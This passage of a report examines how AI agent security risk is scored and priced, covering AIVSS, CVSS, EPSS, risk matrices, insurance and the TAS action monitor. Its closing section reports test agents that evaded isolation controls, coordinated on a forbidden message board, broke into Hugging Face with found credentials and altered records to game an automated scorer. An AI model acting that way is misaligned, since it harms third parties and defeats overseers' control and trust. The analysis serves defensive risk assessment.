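Fabien answered that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. A team that supplies its own formula for combining the parts hides this disagreement. This is a serious problem for SaferAI's ranges, which reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about the formula. The team conceded that it had not compared its detailed model with direct estimates of the total, and said it would like to use such estimates to calibrate the model. Asking the same experts for a total as well would be a good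 start and little extra work, since each had already provided about 50 estimates.

The detailed approach has a clear advantage for the refund agent because the owner can see that a card check in the payment service would reduce susceptibility and a limit on daily payments would reduce the loss per event.

### Does anyone price agents from data?

Insurers have a financial reason to get these numbers right. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, combines certification with insurance. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that auditors would try to make agents fail, leak data or act dangerously, and that insurance prices would reflect how safe the system is. In February 2026, AIUC issued the voice AI company ElevenLabs a policy covering data leaks and financial losses from false output, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs*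 (2026), whose title repeats AIUC's own claim to be first.

An audit can help estimate how susceptible an agent is to attack, but not how many attacks an insurer should expect or what each successful one will cost. Neither report describes a record of past claims or a formula for calculating a premium from audit results. AIUC probably sets its prices using test results and a good deal of judgement.

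Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some other insurers have added explicit AI cover to existing policies, while a standard form from January 2026 lets insurers exclude certain harms caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The article also cites a 2026 survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

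That survey result can't be read as a loss rate, because each professional may have many clients. For example, if each professional had 200 clients and each client independently had a 1 in 900 chance of a loss, about one in five professionals would report at least one. The survey also covers AI in general, so the figure for agents could differ.

Insurers also have to consider losses that happen together. An insurer of 100 retailers like the one in the example would expect to pay $4 million a year for compromised components. If the compromises are independent, the insurer would get about two claims in a typical year. If all 100 retailers use the same component, it could get no claims for decades and then owe $200 million at once. The average annual loss is the same, but only the second case could bankrupt the insurer. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* (2026) treats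 how far a year's results could differ from expectations as a central question, because an insurer can't change its prices until policies come up for renewal.

### Guesses that can be corrected

The obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Simulating a hundred thousand years adds no information about how often attackers will try, and stating the result in dollars can make a guess look like a measurement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot of the benchmark method, accepts that first attempts must rely heavily on experts because many AI risks have no precedent.

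Supporters reply that explicit guesses can be checked and corrected. SaferAI's summary compares its work to a 1975 US study of nuclear reactor safety. Critics attacked that study's estimates, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. One favourable example doesn't show that the approach usually works, and SaferAI has not yet compared its own models with incident data.

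Its ransomware model does let an outsider find a questionable assumption. Murray and colleagues conclude from past cases that each gang member carries out three or four successful attacks a year. But some of their evidence counts attacks per "affiliate", a word they use elsewhere for a whole gang of about ten. With their other figures unchanged, that rate implies yearly harm of about $280 million if it applies to each person and about $28 million if it applies to each gang. The published estimate of $102 million lies between the two, and better records of who carried out past attacks could narrow the gap.

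AIVSS scores are also guesses, and they are harder to correct. A score of 9.4 doesn't predict how many events will occur or how much money will be lost, so one could test only whether higher scores tend to go with more harm. A forecast of 1.2 frauds a year is easier to refute, because if it were right, three years without a fraud would have a probability of less than 3%. Probability forecasts for software flaws, such as those of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), can be checked in the same way.

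This advantage largely disappears for rare events at a single company, as with the ten shops that had gone a year without a leak. A company has an 82% chance of going ten years without a compromised component if the true rate is once in 50 years, and still a 37% chance if it is once in ten. An insurer with 100 independent clients would expect six compromises in three years at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one, so it could tell much sooner which rate is closer to the truth.

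## What have the scores been checked against, and do scorers agree?

Severity scores are harder to correct than forecasts of yearly loss, partly because checking a score can mean at least three things. It can mean testing whether the score matches what experts think, whether two assessors give the same finding the same score, or whether higher scores go with more attacks or larger losses.

A score can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose two assessors both rate the refund agent's weakness to poisoned email as Low because they assume the payment tool pays only the original card. An expert who made the same assumption would agree with them, but the tool accepts any account and the shop loses the money. Agreement between assessors still matters, because a score that depends mostly on who assigned it can't be a good guide to anything else.

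### How CVSS 4.0 got its numbers

The eleven questions behind a CVSS base score have 104,976 possible combinations of answers, and the optional metrics raise the total to about 15 million. Because experts could not rate that many one at a time, FIRST sorted the combinations into 270 groups, called MacroVectors, and asked experts to compare combinations from different groups. It used the comparisons to rank the groups, decided with more expert advice where each severity band should begin, and spread the groups over the scores available in each band.

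According to OWASP, the last step in version 0.5 of AIVSS is interpolation. The calculator looks up the score of the worst combination in a vector's group and subtracts a little if the vector is milder than that combination.

Two of OWASP's worked examples fall in the same group. In the tool misuse example, the attack arrives over the internet but needs a user's active participation. In the orchestration example, the attacker needs access to the internal network and a low-level account, but no user has to do anything. Both score 9.4. The calculator can give them the same score even if the experts never compared the two attacks or their vectors.

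Without the optional metrics, a vector can fall into only 36 of the 270 groups. The base scores that most people see therefore come from an expert ordering of 36 groups, with the remaining scores filled in by arithmetic. This is a sensible way to make a severity scale, but CVSS agrees with expert opinion because FIRST built it from expert opinion, so asking similar experts whether the scores look right would be a weak test. The method uses no data on attacks or losses.

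### A score that predicts events

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also runs, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published software flaw within the next 30 days. Its developers train it on records of exploitation that security companies have observed.

If EPSS gives each of 1,000 flaws a 2% probability of being exploited in the next 30 days, we'd expect attackers to exploit about 20 of them. If they exploit 60, the forecasts are too low, and the developers can adjust the model. Calibration in the strict sense means that the predicted probabilities match how often attackers exploit the flaws. A model that gave every flaw the average probability would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose what to fix, so the flaws that attackers exploit also need to have had higher scores than the rest.

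An EPSS score estimates the chance that somebody, somewhere, will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, though it is easy to misread as the risk to one company. A 2% chance in 30 days is about 22% over a year if it stays constant. The score doesn't measure how much the victim loses, so a team would still need a separate measure of severity.

EPSS covers agents only in part, because it scores flaws that have a CVE identifier. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* lists CVE-2026-22708 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and CVE-2025-59532 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent. The refund agent's payment tool, which only one shop uses, has no CVE identifiers.

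EPSS's training data may also be a poor fit for AI agents. Security products often recognise an attack by a pattern in network traffic, but an attack written as a polite email about a late parcel has no such pattern. If those products miss such attacks, the data will understate how often attackers use them.

### Where the AIVSS values come from

OWASP lists its ten core risks in the same order in versions 0.5 and 0.8 of AIVSS, but it has explained that order in three ways. In version 0.5, OWASP says in one place that the order reflects the risk scores and in another that it reflects "demonstrated impact". In version 0.8, OWASP says the order reflects severity as assessed by experts.

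OWASP adjusted the factor sums in version 0.5 to fit the list, and the resulting scores follow its order except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. OWASP also says that its team deliberated over which factors mattered in each scenario. Both could be true if the team discussed the values first and then changed the ones that gave the wrong order. Version 0.8 no longer mentions an adjustment, and its scores no longer follow the list, which suggests that OWASP stopped adjusting the scores to fit.

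The threat multiplier may have come from an older scoring system, CVSS 3.1, which multiplied its score by 0.97 if functional attack code existed and by 0.91 if an attack was unproven. OWASP suggested the same values in version 0.5. CVSS 3.1 and version 0.5 both applied the multiplier to the whole score, while version 0.8 applied it only to the points added for agent characteristics.

The lower limit of 0.67 on the mitigation factor came from what OWASP calls "framework design consensus". OWASP plans to calibrate it once organisations report how well their defences work. This may be hard because AIVSS has no rule for converting a reported result, such as a filter stopping 90% of attacks, into a number of points.

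To test its mitigation factor of 0.67, OWASP would first have to pick an outcome, such as yearly loss. It could then look for the factor at which findings with equal scores have equal outcomes. A finding that scores 9.0 before mitigation and 6.0 after it should lead to about the same loss as an unmitigated finding that scores 6.0. If the mitigated findings cost companies twice as much, a factor of 0.67 would lower scores too much.

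The right factor for some defences might even be above 1. Cursor had a list of harmless commands that its agent could run without asking. An attacker who tampered with the agent's environment could make those commands do something else, and Help Net Security explains that the list made the attack easier because Cursor approved the commands automatically. An assessor who knew about the list but not the flaw might well have lowered the score twice because of it, by rating Tools at 0.5 and the mitigation as Partial.

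### What OWASP's experts thought

In December 2025, OWASP asked project contributors to compare the severity of the ten core risks. The next table shows their answers alongside the worked scores from version 0.8 and the order of the published list.

| Core risk | Place in the survey | Worked score | Place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control violation | Highest | 9.7 | 2 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | Close behind | 9.2 | 7 |
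| Goal and instruction manipulation | Close behind | 7.1 | 10 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Upper middle | 10.0 | 4 |
| Tool misuse | Upper middle | 9.9 | 1 |
| Memory and context manipulation | Upper middle | 8.9 | 6 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | Middle | 9.7 | 8 |
| Identity impersonation | Middle | 9.3 | 5 |
| Untraceability | Lower | 8.3 | 9 |
| Cascading failures | Lower | 9.4 | 3 |

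The worked scores and the survey have almost nothing in common. If risks in the same survey tier count as tied, the rank correlation is only about 0.03 (0 would mean no relation). The CVSS scores of the same examples have a correlation of about 0.02 with the survey, so adding the agent characteristics did not bring the order any closer to the experts' view. The published list, supposedly in order of expert-assessed severity, does only slightly better at about 0.11. (These are fresh calculations from OWASP's figures.)

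The two rankings don't measure quite the same thing, so the mismatch counts less against AIVSS than it seems to. Respondents judged whole categories, while each worked score covers a single scenario. For goal manipulation, OWASP scored an assistant that gives inaccurate answers and uses no tools, but it reports that respondents ranked the category high because a manipulated agent can do irreversible damage to production systems, payments or safety controls.

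The choice of scenario can greatly change a risk's score and rank. Goal manipulation scores 7.1 and supply chain risk scores 9.7, but both have a factor sum of 6.5, so the whole difference comes from CVSS. If OWASP had picked a goal manipulation attack as severe as its compromised library, goal manipulation would also have scored 9.7 and tied for third place.

OWASP similarly says that respondents ranked cascading failures low because they follow from other failures, not because they do little harm. That is reasonable, but it means some respondents were judging where a failure starts as well as how bad it is. The worked example's score of 9.4 includes the damage to every agent further down the chain.

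The survey's respondents helped to write the framework, so the survey is not the "external validation signal" that OWASP calls it. Their disagreement with the worked scores is more informative than their agreement would have been, because they had no obvious reason to contradict their own project.

### What does a spread of 31% mean?

The average ratings of the ten risks spanned only 31% of the available range. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are tightly interdependent. It could also mean that the experts couldn't tell the risks apart, or that they could but disagreed about the order. OWASP doesn't give the number of respondents or describe the rating scale, and both matter for interpreting the result.

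Suppose first that each respondent ranked the risks from 1 to 10, as OWASP's term "risk-ranking survey" suggests. Each respondent would have to give every risk a different number, even if the risks seemed almost equally severe. If everybody chose the same order, the averages would run from 1 to 10. The averages can be close together only if respondents chose different orders. For example, if one person ranks three threats A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, all three average second place.

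In that case, a spread of 31% would measure disagreement. The average correlation between two respondents' rankings would then be at most about 0.24, and closer to 0.1 if the ten averages were evenly spaced.

It would also be hard to reconcile with OWASP's statement that respondents "consistently" ranked access control first. If everyone had put it first, the other nine risks would have had an average place of 6, so at least one would have been five or more places behind, which is 56% of the range. With a spread of 31%, the average place of access control could have been about third at best.

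Whether the spread reflects real agreement depends on how many people responded. If people ranked the ten risks at random, the average spread would be about 31% with 11 respondents and about 13% with 60. OWASP credits more than 60 contributors and reviewers in version 0.5. If most of them answered, the survey probably found weak but real agreement, but if only a dozen did, chance could explain the whole spread.

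But OWASP also writes of "score averages", so the respondents may have rated each risk separately. In that case they didn't have to give the risks different scores, and the averages could be close because everyone rated every risk as serious. This reading fits OWASP's explanation better, but it fits equally well with experts who see ten independent risks of similar severity, or who give high ratings to anything with an alarming name.

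OWASP could test these explanations using the individual survey responses, which it presumably still has. If each respondent gave all ten risks nearly the same rating, the experts saw little difference between the risks. If respondents each used the whole scale but rated the risks differently from one another, they disagreed. Neither result would show that the risks are interdependent, because the survey apparently didn't ask about that. A survey could test for interdependence by asking how severe tool misuse would still be if a company had already fixed its access control.

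Even if OWASP's reading is right, its conclusion doesn't quite follow. OWASP says the narrow spread justifies a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", but the AIVSS formula weights all ten factors equally. And if the ten risks depend heavily on one another, that is a reason to score combinations of them rather than each one separately.

### Would two assessors give the same score?

OWASP chose a three-point scale for the agent factors partly to make assessments repeatable. Having ten assessors independently score the same twenty findings would test whether they are. OWASP has not reported such a test, but its two sets of worked examples allow a rough comparison because the same project rated the same scenarios in both.

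Versions 0.5 and 0.8 share nine of their ten factors. Comparing those nine across the examples for tool misuse, access control and supply chain risk gives 27 pairs of ratings. OWASP kept the same value in 15 pairs (56%) and raised it in the other 12.

Random inconsistency would have lowered some of the scores. The raters' standard must have changed, either because OWASP rewrote the rubric or because the team had begun to see agents as more dangerous. This comparison doesn't properly test agreement, since the second team could read the first team's answers. Independent assessors at different companies might agree less, although they would all be using the same version of the rubric.

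The same problem appears in two news reports on one OWASP survey of agent software, which describe AutoGPT differently. Help Net Security counts it among semi-autonomous frameworks and coding agents, while Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* calls it fully autonomous. AutoGPT can run with or without a person approving each step, so both labels are defensible, though one of the outlets may have made a mistake. Under AIVSS, the difference could change the Autonomy score by half a point.

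Assessors can also disagree when scoring with CVSS. For EchoLeak, the attack on an assistant through hidden prompts, one assessor might treat the assistant and the mailbox it reads as a single system, while another might count the mailbox as a subsequent system with its own impact ratings. Assessors could disagree in the same way about the refund agent and its payment service.

Assessors may also disagree because they have different systems in mind. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences and assigns a severity level to each threat found. It also identifies design choices that affect a system's security, such as where its prompts come from, what resources it can reach and whether it shares infrastructure with others. An assessor who imagines a chatbot and one who imagines an agent with a payment tool could both apply the same scoring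 method correctly and get different results.

Ratings also depend on the method used. In OWASP's older, general Risk Rating Methodology, an assessor rates eight factors for likelihood and eight for impact from 0 to 9, averages each set, and looks up the combination in a table. A leak of the shop's customer database (low likelihood, high impact) and a flood of junk email (high likelihood, low impact) are both rated Medium. A measure of severity alone would put the leak well above the junk email. Neither method is wrong, so a difference between their ratings shouldn't count as a disagreement between scorers.

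### Agreement that comes from the formula

AIVSS can make assessors appear to agree more than they do. With the default multipliers and the same factor sum, a gap between two CVSS scores shrinks as follows:

gap in AIVSS = gap in CVSS × (1 − 0.097 × factor sum)

With the refund agent's factor sum of 5.5, AIVSS more than halves the gap between two assessors' CVSS scores. Suppose one assessor gives a finding a CVSS score of 9.3 (Critical) and another gives it 8.7 (High) because they disagree about whether the attacker needs an account. Their AIVSS scores are 9.7 and 9.4, both Critical, so the severity bands no longer show that they disagree.

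A high rate of agreement also means less when most findings are in the same band. In OWASP's ten examples, AIVSS rates seven risks Critical and three High. Two assessors who assigned bands at random in those proportions would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The CVSS scores of the same examples are more evenly spread, with three each in Critical, High and Medium and one in Low, so random assignment would produce agreement only 28% of the time. Agreement of 70% would therefore be much more impressive for CVSS than for AIVSS.

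Statisticians correct for chance agreement by measuring how far the observed agreement exceeds it. Agreement of 70% covers about 58% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement for the CVSS ratings, but only about 29% for the AIVSS ratings. Future studies of AIVSS should report the corrected figure, preferably for each factor as well as the final band.

### Do security advisories follow autonomy?

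OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* also examined 53 agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports that the data come from April 2026 and that the number of security advisories (public notices that a product has a flaw) appears to depend on adoption and community activity as well as on how autonomous the agent is.

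Help Net Security gives the advisory counts for the top five projects, and Cyber Security News gives approximate GitHub star counts for four of them. Stars are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity.

| Project | Advisories | Stars | Advisories per 10,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n (workflow platform) | 57 | 183,000 | 3.1 |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | 22 | 110,000 | 2.0 |
| AutoGPT (agent framework) | 15 | 183,000 | 0.8 |
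| Dify (agent platform) | 13 | 137,000 | 0.9 |

The fifth project, the coding agent Roo-Code, has 11 advisories. Several projects that Cyber Security News describes as fully autonomous, including browser-use (about 80,000 stars) and OpenHands (about 71,000), are not in the top five, so autonomy is not the main reason for a high advisory count.

Popularity doesn't explain the advisory counts very well either. n8n and AutoGPT have about the same number of stars, but n8n has nearly four times as many advisories. n8n is six years old and has had more than 570 releases, so its advisories have had a long time to accumulate. Some maintainers may also look harder for flaws, or publish more of what they find. A project may have no advisories because it is secure or because nobody has examined it.

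AIVSS raises an agent's score for autonomy because it treats autonomy as making flaws more harmful, not more numerous, so this finding is not fair evidence against it. An autonomous agent could have half as many flaws as a supervised one and still cause more damage, because no person is there to stop it.

The finding is a problem for anyone who judges how dangerous an agent is by counting its advisories. A company that avoided n8n because of its 57 advisories might choose an obscure alternative that nobody has tested. To check whether autonomy matters in the way AIVSS assumes, researchers would need to compare the damage from similar flaws in agents with different levels of autonomy.

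### What a single event can show

The new OWASP report contains more evidence of actual harm than earlier lists did. Help Net Security reports that it links nearly every category of agent risk to published flaws, vendor notices or breaches, though this evidence doesn't support ranking the categories in any particular order.

In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. Users downloaded the compromised package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was available. The attack is close to a scenario that OWASP had already scored, its supply chain example of a compromised library. OWASP rated that scenario Medium in version 0.5 and Critical in version 0.8, which was released in the same month as the attack.

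The event suggests that Medium is too low, but it can't show that 9.7 is right. Some downloads may come from automated systems that never run the package, so a download is not necessarily a successful attack. Even a complete count of victims would only allow one score to be checked against one outcome.

A proper check would need hundreds of scored findings and a record of what happened to each. If 10% of Critical findings and 5% of High ones led to a harmful event within a year, researchers would have to follow about 435 findings in each band to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to account for repairs, because companies tend to fix Critical findings first, which could make accurate scores look useless.

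### Scoring each action as the agent works

Some researchers score an agent's individual actions while it is running. This gives them many more outcomes to learn from, because an agent may take thousands of actions in the time it takes to assess one product. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TAS, that scores the risk of each action and keeps a running total for the whole task.

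The score has two parts. Fixed rules check the tool's name and inputs, look for personal data or passwords, and test whether the action sends anything to an outside target. A language model then assesses the action in context, using the rule results and the task history. For the refund agent, the rules might flag a bank account that isn't in the order record, and the model might flag that the only reason for the payment is a sentence in a customer's email.

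TAS also considers what might happen next. It samples several possible outcomes of an action, estimates the cost of each, and gives most weight to the worst ones:

M = ∫ σ(u) F⁻¹(u) du, taken from u = α to u = 1

A share u of the outcomes have a cost of at most F⁻¹(u). The cutoff α excludes the ordinary outcomes, and the weight σ(u) rises towards the worst ones. An action fits within a fixed budget only if M is no larger than what remains after subtracting the costs of earlier steps.

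Suppose an action is harmless in 95% of cases and causes 100 units of harm in the other 5%, for an average of 5. If TAS uses only the worst 10% of outcomes, the result is 50 when they are weighted equally and 75 when the weights rise steadily from zero at the cutoff. If a task has used 40 units of its budget of 100, the action would pass on its average harm but fail with the rising weights, because only 60 units remain.

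The weighting can't help if the samples miss the rare outcome. Ten independent samples would miss an outcome with a 5% chance about 60% of the time, and TAS would then treat the action as harmless. Taking more samples would make a miss less likely but would add work before every action.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS on agents built with two older language models. TAS cut the success rate of attacks in the user's own prompt from 87.75% to 43.5% with Llama3-70B and from 94.5% to 48.35% with Qwen2-72B. It cut the success rate of attacks hidden in other material from 45.5% to 13.95% with Llama3-70B, but only from 23.75% to 17.05% with Qwen2-72B. Llama3-70B did slightly better on ordinary tasks with TAS than without a defence, so TAS did not reduce attacks on that model simply by refusing everything.

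These figures measure the whole defence, including its rules, weights and budget, so they can't show how often an individual cost is right. A defence with badly scaled costs could still stop many attacks, as long as harmful actions usually exceed the budget. Accurate costs would be of little use if the budget were far too large.

The error rate of individual scores matters because harmful actions are rare in normal use. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a scorer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 9 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, so about 4% of its warnings will be correct. If a typical task has ten steps and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. An operator tired of false alarms might raise the budget until they stopped, and the scorer would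 then catch fewer attacks.

An operator can measure the false alarm rate fairly quickly by having people review the flagged actions. The share of harmful actions that the scorer misses is much harder to measure, because people also have to review actions it did not flag. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would contain a missed harmful action only about one time in ten.

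## What goes wrong when threats are put in numerical order?

A ranking can put threats in the wrong order even if every rating is accurate and every assessor agrees. Combining ratings into a single number can introduce errors, and so can rating threats separately when they affect each other.

### Two correct ratings, one wrong order

Many companies rank threats with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood class and impact class. OWASP's older Risk Rating Methodology uses such a table as its last step. The scores for the network monitor's ten threats came from a similar method with a third factor.

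A hypothetical company scores a yearly likelihood of 1–10% as 2 and a likelihood of 10–50% as 3. It scores any loss between $10,000 and $1 million as 2, then multiplies the likelihood score by the loss score.

| Threat | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | 9% (2) | $900,000 (2) | 4 | $81,000 |
| A supplier's agent orders the wrong stock | 11% (3) | $11,000 (2) | 6 | $1,210 |

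The mistaken stock order ranks above the leak, although the leak has about 67 times the expected loss. Both threats are rated correctly, but the ratings put probabilities of 9% and 11% in different classes and losses of $11,000 and $900,000 in the same class. With these classes, a threat that scores 4 can have nearly 100 times the expected loss of one that scores 6.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that the order in a matrix reflects an underlying numerical order only under certain conditions. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains this result and notes that people widely take the numerical order for granted. One condition is that no cell in the top category shares an edge with a cell in the bottom category. Otherwise, a threat just below the dividing line on one scale and near the top of its class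 on the other can be worse than a threat just above the line, as in the example. A middle category between the two prevents that error, but comparisons with the middle category itself remain unreliable.

How often the order is wrong depends on the threats. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across the classes in the example, a threat scoring 6 has a smaller expected loss than one scoring 4 in about 18% of comparisons. The result is much worse if the costly threats are also the rare ones. Suppose doubling the likelihood cuts the loss to a quarter, in a group that runs from a threat at 5% and $800,000 to one at 20% and $50,000. Every threat above 10% scores 6 and every threat below 10% scores 4, but those below 10% all have higher expected losses. The scores put every such pair in the wrong order, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse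 than useless" in cases like this.

Later work has mostly repeated the warning. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks that a matrix from a US military standard puts in the wrong order. Narrower classes only partly fix the problem. If the company split its impact class at $100,000 and scored the upper half as 3, both threats in the table would score 6, so they would be tied instead of reversed.

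Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends matrices as a way to get timely results from a workshop and start a useful discussion. He accepts that they can mislead in inexperienced or biased hands, but the error in the example can occur without inexperience or bias. In a reply to the critics, he also argues that studying a matrix without the people and information around it is like judging a drug only by a laboratory test of its lethal dose. People in a workshop might well notice that $900,000 is far more than $11,000 and overrule the table, but then the correct order comes from them, not from the table. They are less likely to notice the error in a list of two hundred threats.

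### Threats that combine

Scoring weaknesses separately also leaves out what attackers can do by combining them. CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, describes a product with two flaws. One lets an attacker run code, but only from inside the network. The other lets an outsider read sensitive information, which an attacker can use to get into the network and run code.

The refund agent could have a similar problem. The next table gives invented yearly losses from each of three weaknesses if it were the agent's only one.

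| Weakness | Yearly loss on its own |
|---|---|
| The agent reveals a customer's order numbers to anybody who asks | $500 |
| The payment tool pays any account if the request contains a valid order number | $1,000 |
| The agent sometimes refunds an order twice | $10,000 |

The double refunds rank first. But suppose thieves who collect order numbers from the agent can use them to steal another $60,000 a year through the payment tool. Fixing the payment tool would then save $61,000, while fixing the double refunds would save $10,000. Fixing the leak of order numbers would save $60,500 if the owner did it first, but only $500 after fixing the payment tool. No single score can capture the leak's importance, because it depends on which other repairs the owner has made.

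Analysts can score known combinations of weaknesses as a unit, as FIRST allows, or draw an attack tree, a diagram of the steps that could lead to an attacker's goal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* describes a tool under development that calculates risk from such trees. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty weaknesses form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, most of them harmless. A practical shortcut is to look for a fix that would block many harmful combinations at once, such as the card check in the payment service.

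### A threat divided into small pieces

Regrouping incidents can change which category comes first, and it can also split a large threat into entries that each look too small to act on. Suppose a company acts only on threats with an expected loss of more than $10,000 a year. Redirected refunds cost it $20,000 a year, but its list has separate entries for malicious instructions in the text of an email ($9,000), in an attachment ($6,000) and in a courier's delivery note ($5,000). No entry exceeds the limit, so the company does nothing, although one card check would stop nearly all of the loss.

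People can therefore influence the ranking without changing any estimates. A manager can merge entries to raise a threat's rank and get money for a repair, or split them to lower its rank and avoid the work. The same question arises for ordinary software, where CISA tells analysts to decide whether a flaw that appears in several related systems counts as one vulnerability or many.

Agreeing on the categories before anyone scores them would prevent the manipulation, but it wouldn't show which categories are right. When choosing repairs, it makes sense to group the losses that a single repair would prevent, which turns the three entries into one worth $20,000. Some losses will appear under more than one repair, so the totals can't be added together, but the owner can still compare the repairs and recalculate after each one.

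### Attackers choose a different route

A ranking based on past losses is reliable only if attackers keep doing what they did before. In another invented case, thieves make 2,000 attempts a year against the refund agent, using either a poisoned email, which earns them an average of $10 per attempt, or a false rule in the agent's memory, which earns $8. They all use the email, so it costs the shop $20,000 a year and the false rule costs nothing.

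If the owner blocks the email route, the thieves switch to the memory route and take $16,000 a year instead of $20,000, so the repair saves only $4,000. Blocking the memory route as well then saves the remaining $16,000, although blocking it alone would have saved nothing. A threat can therefore have no recorded losses because attackers have a slightly more profitable route.

Not every attacker will switch. If half of the thieves give up, the first repair saves $12,000. Some routes also need skills or access that most attackers lack. Customers who cause a double refund by accident, because they are impatient and write twice, won't look for another way to get one. Past losses are therefore a better guide to future accidents than to future attacks.

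### Scores for an agent that has changed

A company can also change the agent without updating the score. If the shop stops asking a manager to approve refunds above $500 during a busy season, an attacker can use the same email to get much more money. A new model may follow injected instructions more readily than the old one, and a new tool may expand what those instructions can make the agent do.

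If a company changes its agent once a month and each change has a one in ten chance of invalidating a given score, the chance that the score still applies after a year is only about 28% (0.9¹²).

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, recommends in *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* that how much an agent can do be reassessed whenever its operator makes a major update or changes the architecture. Its *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* warns that a repaired flaw can come back through an update or a return to an older version. CISA wants analysts to put a date on their answers about whether attackers are using a flaw.

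A company can still score an agent despite these problems, but the score is much more useful if the company also records the date, the agent's version and the changes that would make the score invalid. Those changes should include any new tool or wider permission, even if the software that provides it has no known flaw.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, which ran with reduced safeguards.

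Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked.

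Several entries in OWASP's agentic Top 10 describe part of this.

| Entry | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | The agents' actions departed from their assigned tasks | No outsider planted malicious content |
| Tool Misuse (ASI02) | The agents used a legitimate service to send each other messages | The attack went far beyond their own tools |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | The agents used other people's credentials | They found those credentials on the internet and had not inherited them |
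| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) | Messages helped hundreds of agents to work together | The problem was the cooperation itself, not forged messages |
| Rogue Agents (ASI10) | The agents pursued a passing score by forbidden means, and some altered records of what they did | Little |

The incident best fits Rogue Agents, the last entry on the list, so a company that treated the numbers as priorities would have considered that threat last. One incident doesn't prove that Rogue Agents should be first, but it is another reason not to read the numbers as a ranking.

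The AIVSS core risks, which treat rogue agents as a result of other failures, cover much of what went wrong inside OpenAI but not the harm to Hugging Face. *FAST* (2026), a proposal written as an Internet-Draft (a working document for internet standards), points out that AIVSS scores risks to agents but not flaws that agents discover in other people's systems.

An AIVSS score also has to start from a software vulnerability, and it is unclear which one an assessor should choose. The agents exploited a flaw in a software service that OpenAI hosted. That flaw could have a CVSS score, but nobody could have scored it in advance because it was unknown. Hugging Face could score the flaws in its own systems, but it didn't run the agents and couldn't have rated their autonomy. The agents' willingness to attack a stranger to pass a test is not a software flaw, so it has no CVSS vector. The message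 board didn't depend on a software flaw either. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents built their first board in May with access that OpenAI had given them for another purpose.

Even with a suitable vulnerability, the score would have depended on how much the assessor trusted the isolation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, so the assessor would have rated Multi-agent as 0. If the assessor had also rated the isolation as Strong mitigation, no finding could have scored above 6.7, or Medium. Both ratings would have been wrong, even though they matched the design.

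The incident also shows some of the other faults. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. Each may have looked minor alone, especially in a test where agents are supposed to hack things, but together they showed that the isolation was failing.

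OpenAI closed one route on July 5 and 6, and from July 8 agents used another. These agents came from new test runs and may not have known about the repair, but fixing the known flaw hadn't removed the threat. OpenAI also says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. A judgement about whether they were strong enough could have gone out of date as the models improved, even if the controls stayed the same.

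This case is limited evidence about ordinary agents. The research model was not intended for release, and OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products would have detected the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The refund agent is unlikely to do anything similar. Still, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) as of security. A method that starts from software flaws can describe only the security failure.

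### Decision trees

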